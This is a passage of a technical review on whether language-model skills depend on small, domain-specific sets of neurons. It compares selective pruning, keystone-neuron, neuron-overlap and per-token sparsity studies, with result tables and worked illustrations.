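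More recent studies get task-specific effects by removing far fewer neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) ranks neurons by their influence on each of seven tasks, including legal and mathematical reasoning. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, suppressing the top 0.5% for one task lowered accuracy on that task and left the others largely unaffected. Other models also contained neurons with a general role, and their task-specific neurons emerged after those that ranked high on all seven tasks were excluded.

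*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that, with the common neurons excluded, the remaining ones mainly affect their own task. Excluding shared neurons is bound to make the rest look more specialised, which accounts for some of this specificity. The paper also distinguishes neurons that help a task from neurons that hinder it, and gets more control over a model by acting on both. Because some neurons hinder a task, a neuron can be highly relevant to a domain and still not be worth keeping.

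### Keeping one skill and dropping the rest

None of these removal experiments produced a smaller model that performs its task well. Selective pruning is meant to produce one, and Siam and colleagues tested it at seven pruning levels. Their mathematics test had about 1,300 school word problems. Their code test had 164 Python problems, and each program had to pass hidden checks on the first try. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after pruning, followed by an arrow and the percentage solved after further training.

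| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.47 | 84.00 | 85.37 | 62.80 |
| 5% | 93.25 → 93.10 | 82.49 → 82.64 | 81.71 → 82.93 | 47.56 → 48.78 |
| 10% | 92.19 → 92.57 | 82.11 → 82.18 | 79.27 → 82.32 | 45.12 → 50.61 |
| 15% | 89.16 → 90.30 | 76.50 → 78.70 | 74.39 → 82.93 | 38.41 → 51.22 |
| 25% | 82.87 → 86.05 | 63.00 → 69.52 | 59.76 → 78.05 | 21.95 → 43.29 |
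| 35% | 57.85 → 73.84 | 22.37 → 51.25 | 43.29 → 68.29 | 6.71 → 31.10 |

Selective pruning beat random pruning in every model and at every level, in two random draws, so the ranking does contain information about the domain. But the losses are much too large if a domain depends on only a small set of neurons. With the lowest-ranked 35% of its neurons removed, the larger code model solved 71 problems, down from 140. The smaller one lost 25 of its 103 solved problems when only the lowest-ranked 5% were removed, and those should be the least useful neurons in the network if the small-set view is right.

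Larger models lost less accuracy. At 35% pruning, the 7B mathematics model had lost 39% of its original accuracy and the 1.5B model 73%. For code, the losses were 49% and 89%. This fits the idea that larger networks have more spare capacity, but that capacity need not belong to other domains and could just as well be duplication of the kind Dalvi and colleagues found.

Besides lowering accuracy, pruning made many answers end in repetition, with the model writing the same symbols or phrases until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The unpruned models did this in less than 1% of cases. The 7B mathematics model did it in 16.91% of cases with 15% of its neurons removed and in 99.7% with 30% removed. At 30%, it still solved 68.69% of the problems, and in most of the repetitive answers it had reached the correct answer and then failed to stop.

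Siam and colleagues point out that ending the output as soon as a complete final answer appears fixes this kind of loop. It does not fix loops in which the reasoning breaks down halfway, which became more frequent as they removed more neurons. Without this stopping rule, a single loop takes 24 seconds at the pruned 7B model's speed of 42.7 tokens per second, which easily cancels the time saved by pruning.

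The loops suggest that selective pruning damaged the ability to end an answer, which is not specific to mathematics. One possible reason is that the method scored neurons on prompts alone, so neurons active mostly at the end of an answer would have looked unimportant.

Siam and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by training the pruned models further on about 7,000 code examples or 7,500 mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After 15% pruning and this training, the larger code model solved 136 problems, almost the original 140. After 35% pruning, it solved 112 and no longer looped, but the 7B mathematics model still looped in 18% of cases.

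This recovery is useful to anyone who wants a smaller model, but it is weak evidence for the small-set view, because it shows that the remaining neurons can learn to do the job, not that they were already doing it. It's also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from pruning, because the comparison is with the original models without the extra training. The mathematics problems used for training came from the same collection as the test. Some of the differences are also tiny. The smaller code model ended up scoring higher with 15% removed than with 5% removed, which Siam and colleagues take as a sign that moderate pruning can sometimes win, but the gap is four problems out of 164.

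Valicenti and colleagues ran into a similar limit earlier. Their low threshold did little harm to Phi-1.5 or the Llama model, but a higher one, which left 58% to 69% of the original size, severely damaged the models' performance. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On medical text, Phi-1.5's perplexity rose from 4.6 to 35,418.

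Retraining for 25 passes through the medical data brought Phi-1.5's perplexity back to 4.3, slightly better than before pruning. Its score on 100 medical quiz questions fell from 33 to 25 after pruning and stayed there after retraining. The economics version's quiz score fell from 68% to 36%, then to 29% after retraining. Valicenti and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model had learned its small training set too closely. A pruned model can therefore recover its perplexity on a domain's text without recovering its knowledge of the domain.

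### More careful choices of what to remove

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, are more cautious about what counts as irrelevant. They describe a specialist model by its language, domain and task, for example Korean, law and summarising. For this example, they collect Korean documents from many domains and tasks, legal documents in many languages, and summaries of all sorts. In an initial test, GPT-4o wrote 50 documents for each collection.

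In the pruning method Cus-Prun, a neuron is any row or column of a weight matrix, including the attention matrices. A neuron is irrelevant to a collection if removing it has one of the smallest effects on the layer's output for every document in the collection. Cus-Prun deletes only the neurons that are irrelevant to all three collections.

The researchers removed 25% of the parameters from four models and tested them on medical questions, financial tables, social media posts and product reviews. They compared the results with those of three general pruning methods. LLM-Pruner scores connected structures by gradients, SliceGPT replaces matrices with smaller ones, and ShortGPT deletes whole layers. None of the pruned models was trained further.

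In SEAP, Liang and colleagues instead made five masks for one model, covering code, mathematics, common sense, reading and factual knowledge. A small classifier, the router, picks a mask based on the model's first internal representation of the prompt. The masks remove both feed-forward neurons and whole attention heads. They compared SEAP with FLAP, which favours keeping neurons whose activations vary strongly, and with a version of Wanda that removes whole units. Both use one mask for all tasks.

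| Method and model | Removed | Average before | Average after | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cus-Prun, Llama3-8B | 25% of parameters | 59.8 | 53.2 | 34.5 |
| Cus-Prun, Mistral-12B | 25% of parameters | 60.8 | 56.0 | 32.6 |
| Cus-Prun, Llama2-13B | 25% of parameters | 38.0 | 33.1 | 30.3 |
| Cus-Prun, Llama3-70B | 25% of parameters | 76.8 | 70.3 | 55.8 |
| SEAP, LLaMA2-7B | 20% of units | 59.4 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
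| SEAP, LLaMA2-7B | 50% of units | 59.4 | 47.0 | 35.3 |
| SEAP, LLaMA2-13B | 20% of units | 61.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| SEAP, LLaMA2-13B | 50% of units | 61.9 | 50.3 | 39.9 |

The Cus-Prun rows are averages over four domain tests and the SEAP rows are averages over nine multiple-choice tests, so the two methods can't be compared directly. Each clearly did better than the methods it was compared with.

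Cus-Prun also preserved much of Llama3-8B's performance when Zhao and colleagues combined it with the removal of whole layers to cut 45% of the model. The pruned model averaged 50.6 on three specialist tests, compared with 59.7 for the full model, and ran 1.8 times as fast. Increasing the cut from 25% to 45% lowered the score by only 2.7 points. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Chinese-language medical model made from Mistral-12B scored 48.7% on a medical licensing-style exam, compared with 50.6% before pruning. These are the most encouraging results for the view in an ordinary model.

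The results do not clearly show that each domain has its own small set of neurons. If the deleted quarter of Llama3-8B had belonged mainly to other domains, the model's general ability should have fallen much further than its specialist ability. It lost about a ninth of its score on the four domain tests and about a fifth on three general tests. This difference is real but modest, as one would expect from the method. The method deletes a neuron only if it is irrelevant to all three text collections, and each collection contains a wide mix of text, so many of the deleted neurons probably did little for any domain.

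The comparison methods ignore the domain and also make coarser cuts than Cus-Prun. Zhao and colleagues did not test Cus-Prun with only general documents, so its lead over the other methods could come from its finer cuts.

Liang and colleagues' results allow a cleaner comparison, because they gave FLAP the same division of cuts across layers as SEAP and both methods used the same scoring formula. FLAP averaged 54.5 with 20% removed and 38.9 with 50% removed, while SEAP averaged 58.5 and 47.0. These gaps of 4 and 8 points are fairly good evidence that the right units to keep differ from task to task.

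Both methods do much worse when the model has to write out an answer. With 25% of its parameters removed, Llama3-8B fell from 58.3% to 37.0% on school mathematics problems. SEAP at 20% took LLaMA2-7B from 14.1% to 8.9% on the same kind of problem, and from 23.2% to 16.6% on short programming tasks. The 13B model's programming score halved, from 27.2% to 13.6%. FLAP did worse still, and the smaller model scored 1.8% and 1.2% on the same two kinds of task. Even SEAP's code mask loses between a quarter and a half of the programs the model could write correctly, which is too many for the software firm.

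Multiple-choice averages also understate how much a model has lost, because guessing earns points. Winogrande, one of the nine tests, has two options per question, so guessing scores 50%. With 50% removed, SEAP's LLaMA2-7B scored 54.1%, compared with 69.1% for the full model. The pruned model kept 78% of the full model's score but only about a fifth of its margin over guessing.

SEAP switches masks according to the prompt, so it saves no memory when it serves all five kinds of task, but it runs up to 1.5 times as fast with 50% of neurons removed. A user who needs only one mask could permanently delete the neurons that mask removes.

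### Why a needed set may not be enough

Siam and colleagues conclude from the collapse under reverse pruning that the neurons outside the critical 10% only provide support or redundancy. That doesn't follow, because a test of what is special to a domain doesn't measure how much the domain shares with others.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 10 serve only code, 15 serve only other things, and 75 serve both. Deleting the 10 ruins the model's programs but leaves its conversation mostly intact, while deleting the 15 harms conversation and leaves the programs mostly intact. This is a double dissociation, and the 10 code neurons are a small group that is both necessary for code and specific to it. But the smallest version of the layer that can still write code has 85 neurons, so pruning removes only 15% of the layer.

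The results for the 7B mathematics model are at least consistent with something like this. Its accuracy fell by 2.3 points when the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons were removed and by 5.3 points at 15%, then dropped quickly after 25%. Importance in a real network is a matter of degree, so there's no reason to expect a clean line between shared and domain-specific neurons.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds groups of parameters that are needed, specific and sufficient, but each group is tied to a single fact in a single kind of task, a much smaller scale than a domain. The groups do not overlap in the three models and five datasets studied. In one set of tests, removing a group lowered performance on its own fact and task by 10% to 93%, while performance on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 2%.

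This is strong evidence that models specialise, but it also suggests that pruning would work less well for broad domains, because groups that don't overlap add up. If each group took 0.01% of the parameters (an invented figure), a job with 100 combinations of fact and task would need 1% of the model, and one with 5,000 would need half. Medicine has far more than 5,000 facts, and a doctor may ask about each in several ways. Real groups may be smaller, but a domain's set would still grow with the domain, so its size would be hard to estimate from one narrow task.

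Defenders of the small-set view can reply, with some justification, that existing methods pick the wrong neurons. Siam and colleagues removed the same share of neurons from every layer, even though they found that the early layers favour dialogue and question answering while the middle layers favour mathematics or code. A uniform cut is bound to remove useful neurons from the middle layers.

*DART* reselects its neurons as the text changes. It reports that its advantage grows with model size and attributes this to neurons in larger models being less entangled across domains. However, a mask that changes during use is not evidence that a domain has one fixed set of neurons.

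When Liang and colleagues removed half the units from every layer of LLaMA2-7B, the average score fell from 59.4 to 43.2. Dividing the cuts differently to spare the more sensitive layers raised the score to 47.0, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Nobody can test every possible subset of units, so a much better one may exist. But the remaining loss would also occur if most of each layer served many domains at once.

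## The view that the important neurons are shared across domains

Different domains may share most of their important neurons because they require many of the same abilities. A model that writes Python also has to read English instructions, keep track of names, close brackets and stop when the answer is complete. A model that answers medical questions has to do nearly all of this too. On this view, code uses mostly the neurons that every domain uses, plus a small set for matters such as Python syntax. A code mask would then remove mainly neurons that no domain needs, along with a smaller group that only other domains use.

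Suppose a code mask removes 25 of every 100 neurons, 20 that are redundant in every domain and 5 that are useful only outside code. A medical mask would remove the same 20 and a different 5, so the two masks would share 80% of their cuts. General text would be almost as good as code for choosing which neurons to remove, and the pruned code model could still converse reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues' pruned Llama3-8B roughly fits the last prediction, since its general scores fell only modestly more than its specialist ones.

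### A few units that no task can do without

The most striking evidence comes from *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, which looked for units that every kind of task uses. The researchers gave each model just four prompts: a general knowledge question, a competition mathematics problem, a request for a short Python function and a school arithmetic problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged every unit's absolute activation over the tokens of the model's full answer. Within each matrix of each layer, they listed the most active units for each prompt and kept only those on all four lists. Then they set more and more of the highest-ranked ones to zero until performance collapsed. They call the units in this set keystone neurons.

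The set made up less than 0.2% of all units in 18 of 19 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had 90 units, or 0.0072%. The table shows this model's accuracy after different removals.

| Units set to zero | Knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual arithmetic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 keystone units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random units | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
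| 90 units with large weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| 14,272 random units | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| 144,064 random units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It took 1,600 times as many random units to do the same damage. Guessing on the four-option knowledge test would earn about 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. Holding the 90 units at their average activation did as much damage as setting them to zero, so the rest of the network depends on how their activations vary from token to token, even though they vary little compared with those of other units.

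The random control gave less clear results in other models. Qwen3-8B fell from 94.2% to 63.8% on competition mathematics after losing 126 random units out of more than a million, while its knowledge score did not drop. This may be because one bad step can spoil a long solution. Removing Qwen3-8B's keystone units also took all four scores to zero but raised its perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with a rise from 11.8 to 522 in the Llama model. A model can apparently lose the ability to answer the test questions while still predicting ordinary text fairly well.

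These counts are not comparable with counts of feed-forward neurons because the study treats each row or column of a weight matrix as a unit and includes the attention matrices. By this definition, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 1,245,184 units, compared with 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Siam and colleagues pruned only feed-forward neurons, so they could not have pruned some of the keystone units.

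The method keeps only units that are highly active on all four prompts, so it could not have found a specialised unit. It establishes that a small shared core exists, and that core is stable, since the lists for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overlapped by 97% across five separate sets of prompts. But it does not show how much of what a model needs for code lies outside the core, and ninety units can't write a program by themselves. The researchers also accept that other neurons serve particular tasks.

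A training experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence that domains share important neurons. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 10,000 mathematics examples, changing only the weights of its 42 keystone units. Its score on school word problems rose from 29.3% to 50.3%, compared with 45.0% when they trained all the weights. Its code score also rose, from 24.6% to 33.9%, although the training data was all mathematics. Training all the weights raised the code score almost as much, so this effect is not specific to the keystone units. The 8-billion-parameter model provides weaker evidence because training all its weights lowered its mathematics scores, which suggests that the training settings suited it badly.

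Keeping a shared core barely reduces how much of a model can be pruned, but a mask can easily remove it. Suppose a keystone unit has an average activation of 9.9 on mathematics and 10.1 on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its selectivity score would be about −1.3, near the bottom of the ranking for mathematics, while a score based on activation size would put it near the top. Siam and colleagues pruned a 7B mathematics model by selectivity, and it still solved most problems with a quarter of its neurons gone, so it can't have lost many such units. Exempting the core from pruning is still a worthwhile precaution.

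### What a collapse can prove

Because domains share this core, a collapse on one task under reverse pruning proves specialisation only if performance on other tasks holds up. It largely did in Siam and colleagues' models, but the outcome varies widely between models.

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, the researchers removed the top 0.5% of units for each of seven tasks in turn. Removing the top units for school mathematics cut Qwen3-8B's score on that task from 80.1% to 0.8%, while removing the same number of random units left it at 74.9%. But in both Qwen3 models, removing the top units for one task also brought scores on nearly all the other tasks close to zero, so the drop in mathematics doesn't show that those units are specific to mathematics.

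The obvious explanation is that the lists share many units. The researchers counted the units that appeared on all seven lists, and by chance there should be none.

| Model | Units on each list | On all seven lists | Did removing one task's list ruin the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | Nearly always |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | Nearly always |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 | Yes, except for the mathematics list |
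| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | Yes, except for the mathematics list and, mostly, one legal list |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | Largely not |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | Largely not |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | Largely not |

The number of shared units is a poor predictor of how much damage removing a list does. Llama has the most shared units, and all 2,055 are on its mathematics list, yet the model could still do the other tasks after losing that list. A unit can therefore be among the most influential for seven tasks without being indispensable to any of them, perhaps because other units make up for its loss. In Qwen3-8B, the lists share only 6% of their units, but removing one list still ruins performance on nearly every task.

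When the shared units were left off the lists, removing each task's units harmed only that task, which supports the view that a small group of units is shared and a larger group is specialised. But small differences in the study mean little. Llama's score on the Chinese legal test rose from 25% to 46% when random units were removed, so the way a model formats its answers probably affects the scores a good deal.

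### Why one neuron might serve several domains

Interpretability researchers have long known of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spreads across several neurons and is almost perpendicular to the other concepts' directions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as a theory about its cause.

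Here is an invented case with three concepts in two neurons.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar | 1 | 0 |
| Python | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pharmacology | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. When only Python is present, the Python reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so a layer that sets negative readings to zero correctly detects only Python. When grammar and Python are both present, their readings are each only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

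A firm with no use for pharmacology can drop one of the three concepts, but it can't delete either neuron. Without neuron 1, the grammar reading is always 0, and without neuron 2, the Python reading falls from 1 to 0.25. If real models pack their concepts like this, each neuron holds a small part of many domains, and dropping one domain lets the firm delete almost no neurons. This is the best theoretical argument for the sharing view.

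Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Two neurons have enough dimensions to represent two concepts separately, but if the concepts lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both. Someone pruning the model to keep one concept would again find it spread over two neurons.

### One job, several domains

In late 2026 several researchers argued that neurons in current models are much tidier than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they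 examined.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix several jobs began with one job and extended it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He attributes the messy neurons in older image models to flawed model design and weak tools. When he trained improved versions of one such model over a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If language models behave the same way, larger models should have more neurons that a narrow domain doesn't need.

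Cammarata himself says that the 90% depends on how one counts. Including weak activations adds related meanings to a neuron. His Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Pruning a neuron removes its weak activations along with its strong ones, and both poles at once, so the share of neurons with a single job must be lower for the purposes of pruning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from an independent group, announces a labelling study to test the figure. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, report that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have either one mode of use or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

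Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects packing in the running state but little in the feed-forward neurons. Her main reasons are that packing everywhere would cause too much interference and that the running state needs it far more. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 458,752 neurons adding to a state of only 4,096 numbers. She also points to a method that splits a network's weights into separate components and found fewer active components than neurons. Her argument applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity. If she is right, deleting neurons is a more promising way to remove a domain than narrowing the running state.

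In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron adds to the output, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is good evidence against the kind of packing in the invented example, at least within a single use of a neuron.

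But a neuron with a single function can still serve two domains. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. A security firm and a religious publisher would both need this neuron. An automatic description of the passages that activate it does not mention John, so someone who sorted neurons by their activating text would probably misjudge its function.

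A neuron that adds a closing bracket would be useful in code, algebra and legal citations. Resolving the dispute over superposition therefore wouldn't settle how many neurons different domains share, because a neuron's job need not be specific to one field. But if each neuron has a single job, researchers could in principle list the jobs that a domain needs, which would be hopeless if every neuron did a bit of everything.

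Shone and Dunlap also found that facts usually depend on many neurons. They generally had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. So a medical model would survive the loss of a few neurons, but its mask would have to keep a large number of them, including many that are also needed for biology or insurance. Facts can share neurons even though *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found separate groups of parameters for single facts, because those groups consist of individual weights. One neuron has thousands of weights, so two facts can use different weights of the same neuron.

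Training after pretraining seems to give neurons few new functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in models trained to have particular behaviours, such as backdoors, with the same neurons in the original models, and concluded that the training reuses functions from pretraining. A model further trained to specialise in code may therefore depend heavily on neurons that the general model already used for other things.

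### How much overlap researchers have measured

In an early measurement of how languages share neurons, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (*Sharing Matters*, 2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B, an older multilingual model, the same inputs in ten languages. They called a neuron active if its activation on the last token of the input was above zero. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, about 10% of neurons were active in all ten languages, 10% in several, 3% in only one, and 77% in none.

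Removing the 10% of neurons that all languages shared lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 16.7% in English and from 41.8% to 3.5% in German. Removing the 10% that only some languages shared lowered it by about one point in each, and removing neurons specific to a single language lowered it by about one point or less. The important neurons in this experiment were clearly the ones all languages shared. However, the ten versions of each input had the same meaning, and two domains have much less in common than two translations of a sentence.

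More recent studies list the top-ranked neurons for each task or domain and report the overlap, which is the number of neurons on every list divided by the number on at least one. The last column gives the overlap expected if the neurons on each list were chosen at random.

| Comparison | Length of each list | Overlap | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RACE* (2026): mathematics, code and general text, feed-forward neurons | 1% | 8.5% | 0.003% |
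| *RACE*: the same domains, attention units | 1% | 26.4% | 0.003% |
| Han and colleagues: tasks from different domains | 0.1% | 2.3–3.5% | 0.05% |
| Han and colleagues: tasks from the same domain | 0.1% | 11.1–14.2% | 0.05% |

Domains share far more top neurons than chance would produce, but most of each domain's top neurons are still specific to it. In *RACE*, attention units overlap about three times as much as feed-forward neurons, which helps to explain why studies that count attention units find so much sharing. In Han and colleagues' six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, even two tasks from the same domain share only about an eighth of their top neurons. This fits neither view well, because it suggests that the most specialised neurons are specific to tasks more than to domains.

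Removing neurons gave similar results. Switching off the top 0.1% of neurons from the same domain lowered accuracy by 18% to 26%, compared with 2% to 4% for a matched set from other domains. Zhou and colleagues report a cross-domain overlap of 8–13% for the top 1% of neurons in mixture-of-experts models, so the result does not depend on one type of model.

These figures count against the claim that the most important feed-forward neurons are mostly the same across domains. They are much weaker evidence about pruning, which removes the lowest-ranked neurons. Code and medicine, for example, could have very different top 1% lists but nearly the same bottom 35%, and their pruning masks would then remove mostly the same neurons. How small a specialised model can be depends on the neurons in between, which are moderately useful to many domains and don't appear in lists of the top 1%.

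In the language experiments, Wang and colleagues also removed the 77% of neurons that were inactive in all ten languages. English accuracy fell to 36.6%, about the same as after removing a random 75% of neurons (36.0%) and close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Removing inactive neurons was therefore about as harmful as removing random ones, probably because the researchers had measured activity only at the last token. In a related test with questions about capital cities, fewer than 0.8% of the inactive neurons stayed inactive on every token of the input, so a static mask based on one position would delete neurons that the model had used on earlier tokens.

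## The view that sparsity belongs to single tokens

Some researchers think that language models are sparse mainly at the level of single tokens, because the neurons that matter change from one token to the next, as the active neurons did in the BLOOMZ questions. If they are right, a mask that changes with every token could leave out far more neurons than a fixed mask, which has to work for a whole program.

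### How few neurons one token needs

The best evidence comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. Tigges and colleagues ranked the activations in the experts that the router had picked, kept the strongest 7.8% on each token and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. At that rate, a hypothetical loss of 2.0 would rise to about 2.06, and perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 7.8.

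Fixed masks do much more damage even when they remove fewer neurons. Siam and colleagues' 7B mathematics model lost more than a third of its accuracy when they removed 35% of its neurons. Accuracy and loss are different measures, and the two models are very different, but a gap this wide suggests that neurons have to be chosen separately for each token. Average loss could still rise only slightly when a few tokens are badly wrong, and one wrong token can break a program.

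Tigges and colleagues also report that a neuron has most of its influence on the rest of the network when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which happens on about 6% of tokens. Whether the neuron can be pruned for a narrow domain depends largely on where those tokens occur. A medical model can do without it if nearly all of them come from code, but if they are scattered over code, recipes and court rulings, every domain needs it occasionally. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once doesn't settle this, since one concept can come up in many domains.

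Some tokens need more neurons than others. In the sparse models that Cetin and colleagues trained, the first tokens of a text activated by far the most neurons, and the number fell steeply after that. Pieces of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", activated some of the fewest. The next token is easy to guess after these, so the models seem to use more neurons when they have less information for predicting it.

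In late November 2026, inneratom-ai extended Tigges and colleagues' test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have no experts and every token passes through every neuron. The group allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit. The table shows the results for the four dense families, from the smallest model to the largest.

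| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons that a token needs falls as the models grow. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rises about twentyfold. A firm can therefore hope to skip a larger percentage of a larger model, but it shouldn't expect a core of fixed size to be enough for models of any size. Part of the increase may come from the test itself, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller allowance.

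Dense models need a much larger share than 7.8%. Qwen3-14B needs 187,000 of its 696,320 neurons per token, or about 27%. One reason for the gap is that the 7.8% leaves out the shared expert in the model that Tigges and colleagues pruned. Every token passes through this expert, and they kept all of its neurons. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of the neurons available to a token, according to inneratom-ai, which implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons per layer. When the group ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, keeping 12% gave the same rise in loss.

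inneratom-ai also questions how selective the expert neurons really are. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only if one looks just at the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the tidiness in these two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

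### The neurons behind a single prediction

A circuit is the set of parts that a model uses to make one particular kind of prediction, and circuits can be much smaller than the sets in the table. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". To find the neurons responsible, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the two openings by the gradient of that preference. Ordinary gradients are noisy in deep networks, so they computed the gradient on a copy of the model in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps. They chose the neurons on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 new ones.

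This is how they arrived at the 200 or so neurons for verb agreement. They count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Even 200 is only 0.04% of the model's neurons. In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, the state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. Other questions would presumably depend on other neurons, as this view predicts.

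The circuit for verb agreement also gets smaller during training. At each stage, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranks the neurons that support verb agreement at the subject's position, then finds the smallest set that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for the task. This set keeps shrinking after a model has learned agreement, and the important neurons stay mostly the same.

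A token needs about 200 neurons in one kind of study and tens or hundreds of thousands in the other because the studies measure different things. Arora and colleagues measured only how the model chooses between two forms of a verb, so anything that makes both forms more likely, such as the expectation that a verb comes next, cancels out. In inneratom-ai's test, the model has to predict every token of ordinary text, and the neurons left out are set to zero rather than to their averages.

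### How the set grows with more text

A fixed mask has to serve all the tokens of a domain, so its size depends on the union of their sets, which contains every neuron that at least one of the tokens uses. Suppose that each token used a random 8% of a layer. A neuron would then have a 92% chance of being left out each time, and after $n$ tokens the share of neurons in the union would be

$$U(n) = 1 - 0.92^{\,n}$$

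After 50 tokens, about three lines of text, the union would already hold about 98% of the layer.

Real tokens don't choose at random. In *NeuroPrefetcher* (2026), a system for running models that are too large for a computer's memory, Dhar, Sun and colleagues found that 82–85% of the active neurons stay active from one token to the next. Suppose that 83% carry over and that newcomers come at random from the inactive neurons. At each step, 17% of the 8%, or 1.36% of the layer, would be new. Since 92% of the layer is inactive, each inactive neuron would have a chance of 1.36/92, or about 1.48%, of joining. After the first token and $n$ more,

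$$U(n) = 1 - 0.92\,(1-0.0148)^{n}$$

This puts about 56% of the layer in the union after 50 further tokens and 95% after 200. These numbers are only an illustration, because they combine the 8% figure with a carry-over that Dhar and colleagues measured while keeping 38.4% of the neurons in each layer of Mistral-7B. With 38.4%, the same calculation puts 80% of the layer in the union after 10 further tokens. Dhar and colleagues also measured the carry-over on sets of neurons that their system had predicted from a list of 512 typical patterns, and the model's own activations may be less stable.

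Neuron use in real models is also skewed, because some neurons are active on a large share of tokens and others hardly ever. Suppose each neuron in a tenth of the layer is active on 70% of tokens and each of the rest on 1.1%, which again makes 8% per token. The union of active neurons would hold about half of the layer after 50 independent tokens and nearly all of it after 500. But a mask that kept only the frequent tenth would still cover seven-eighths of the neurons active on an average token.

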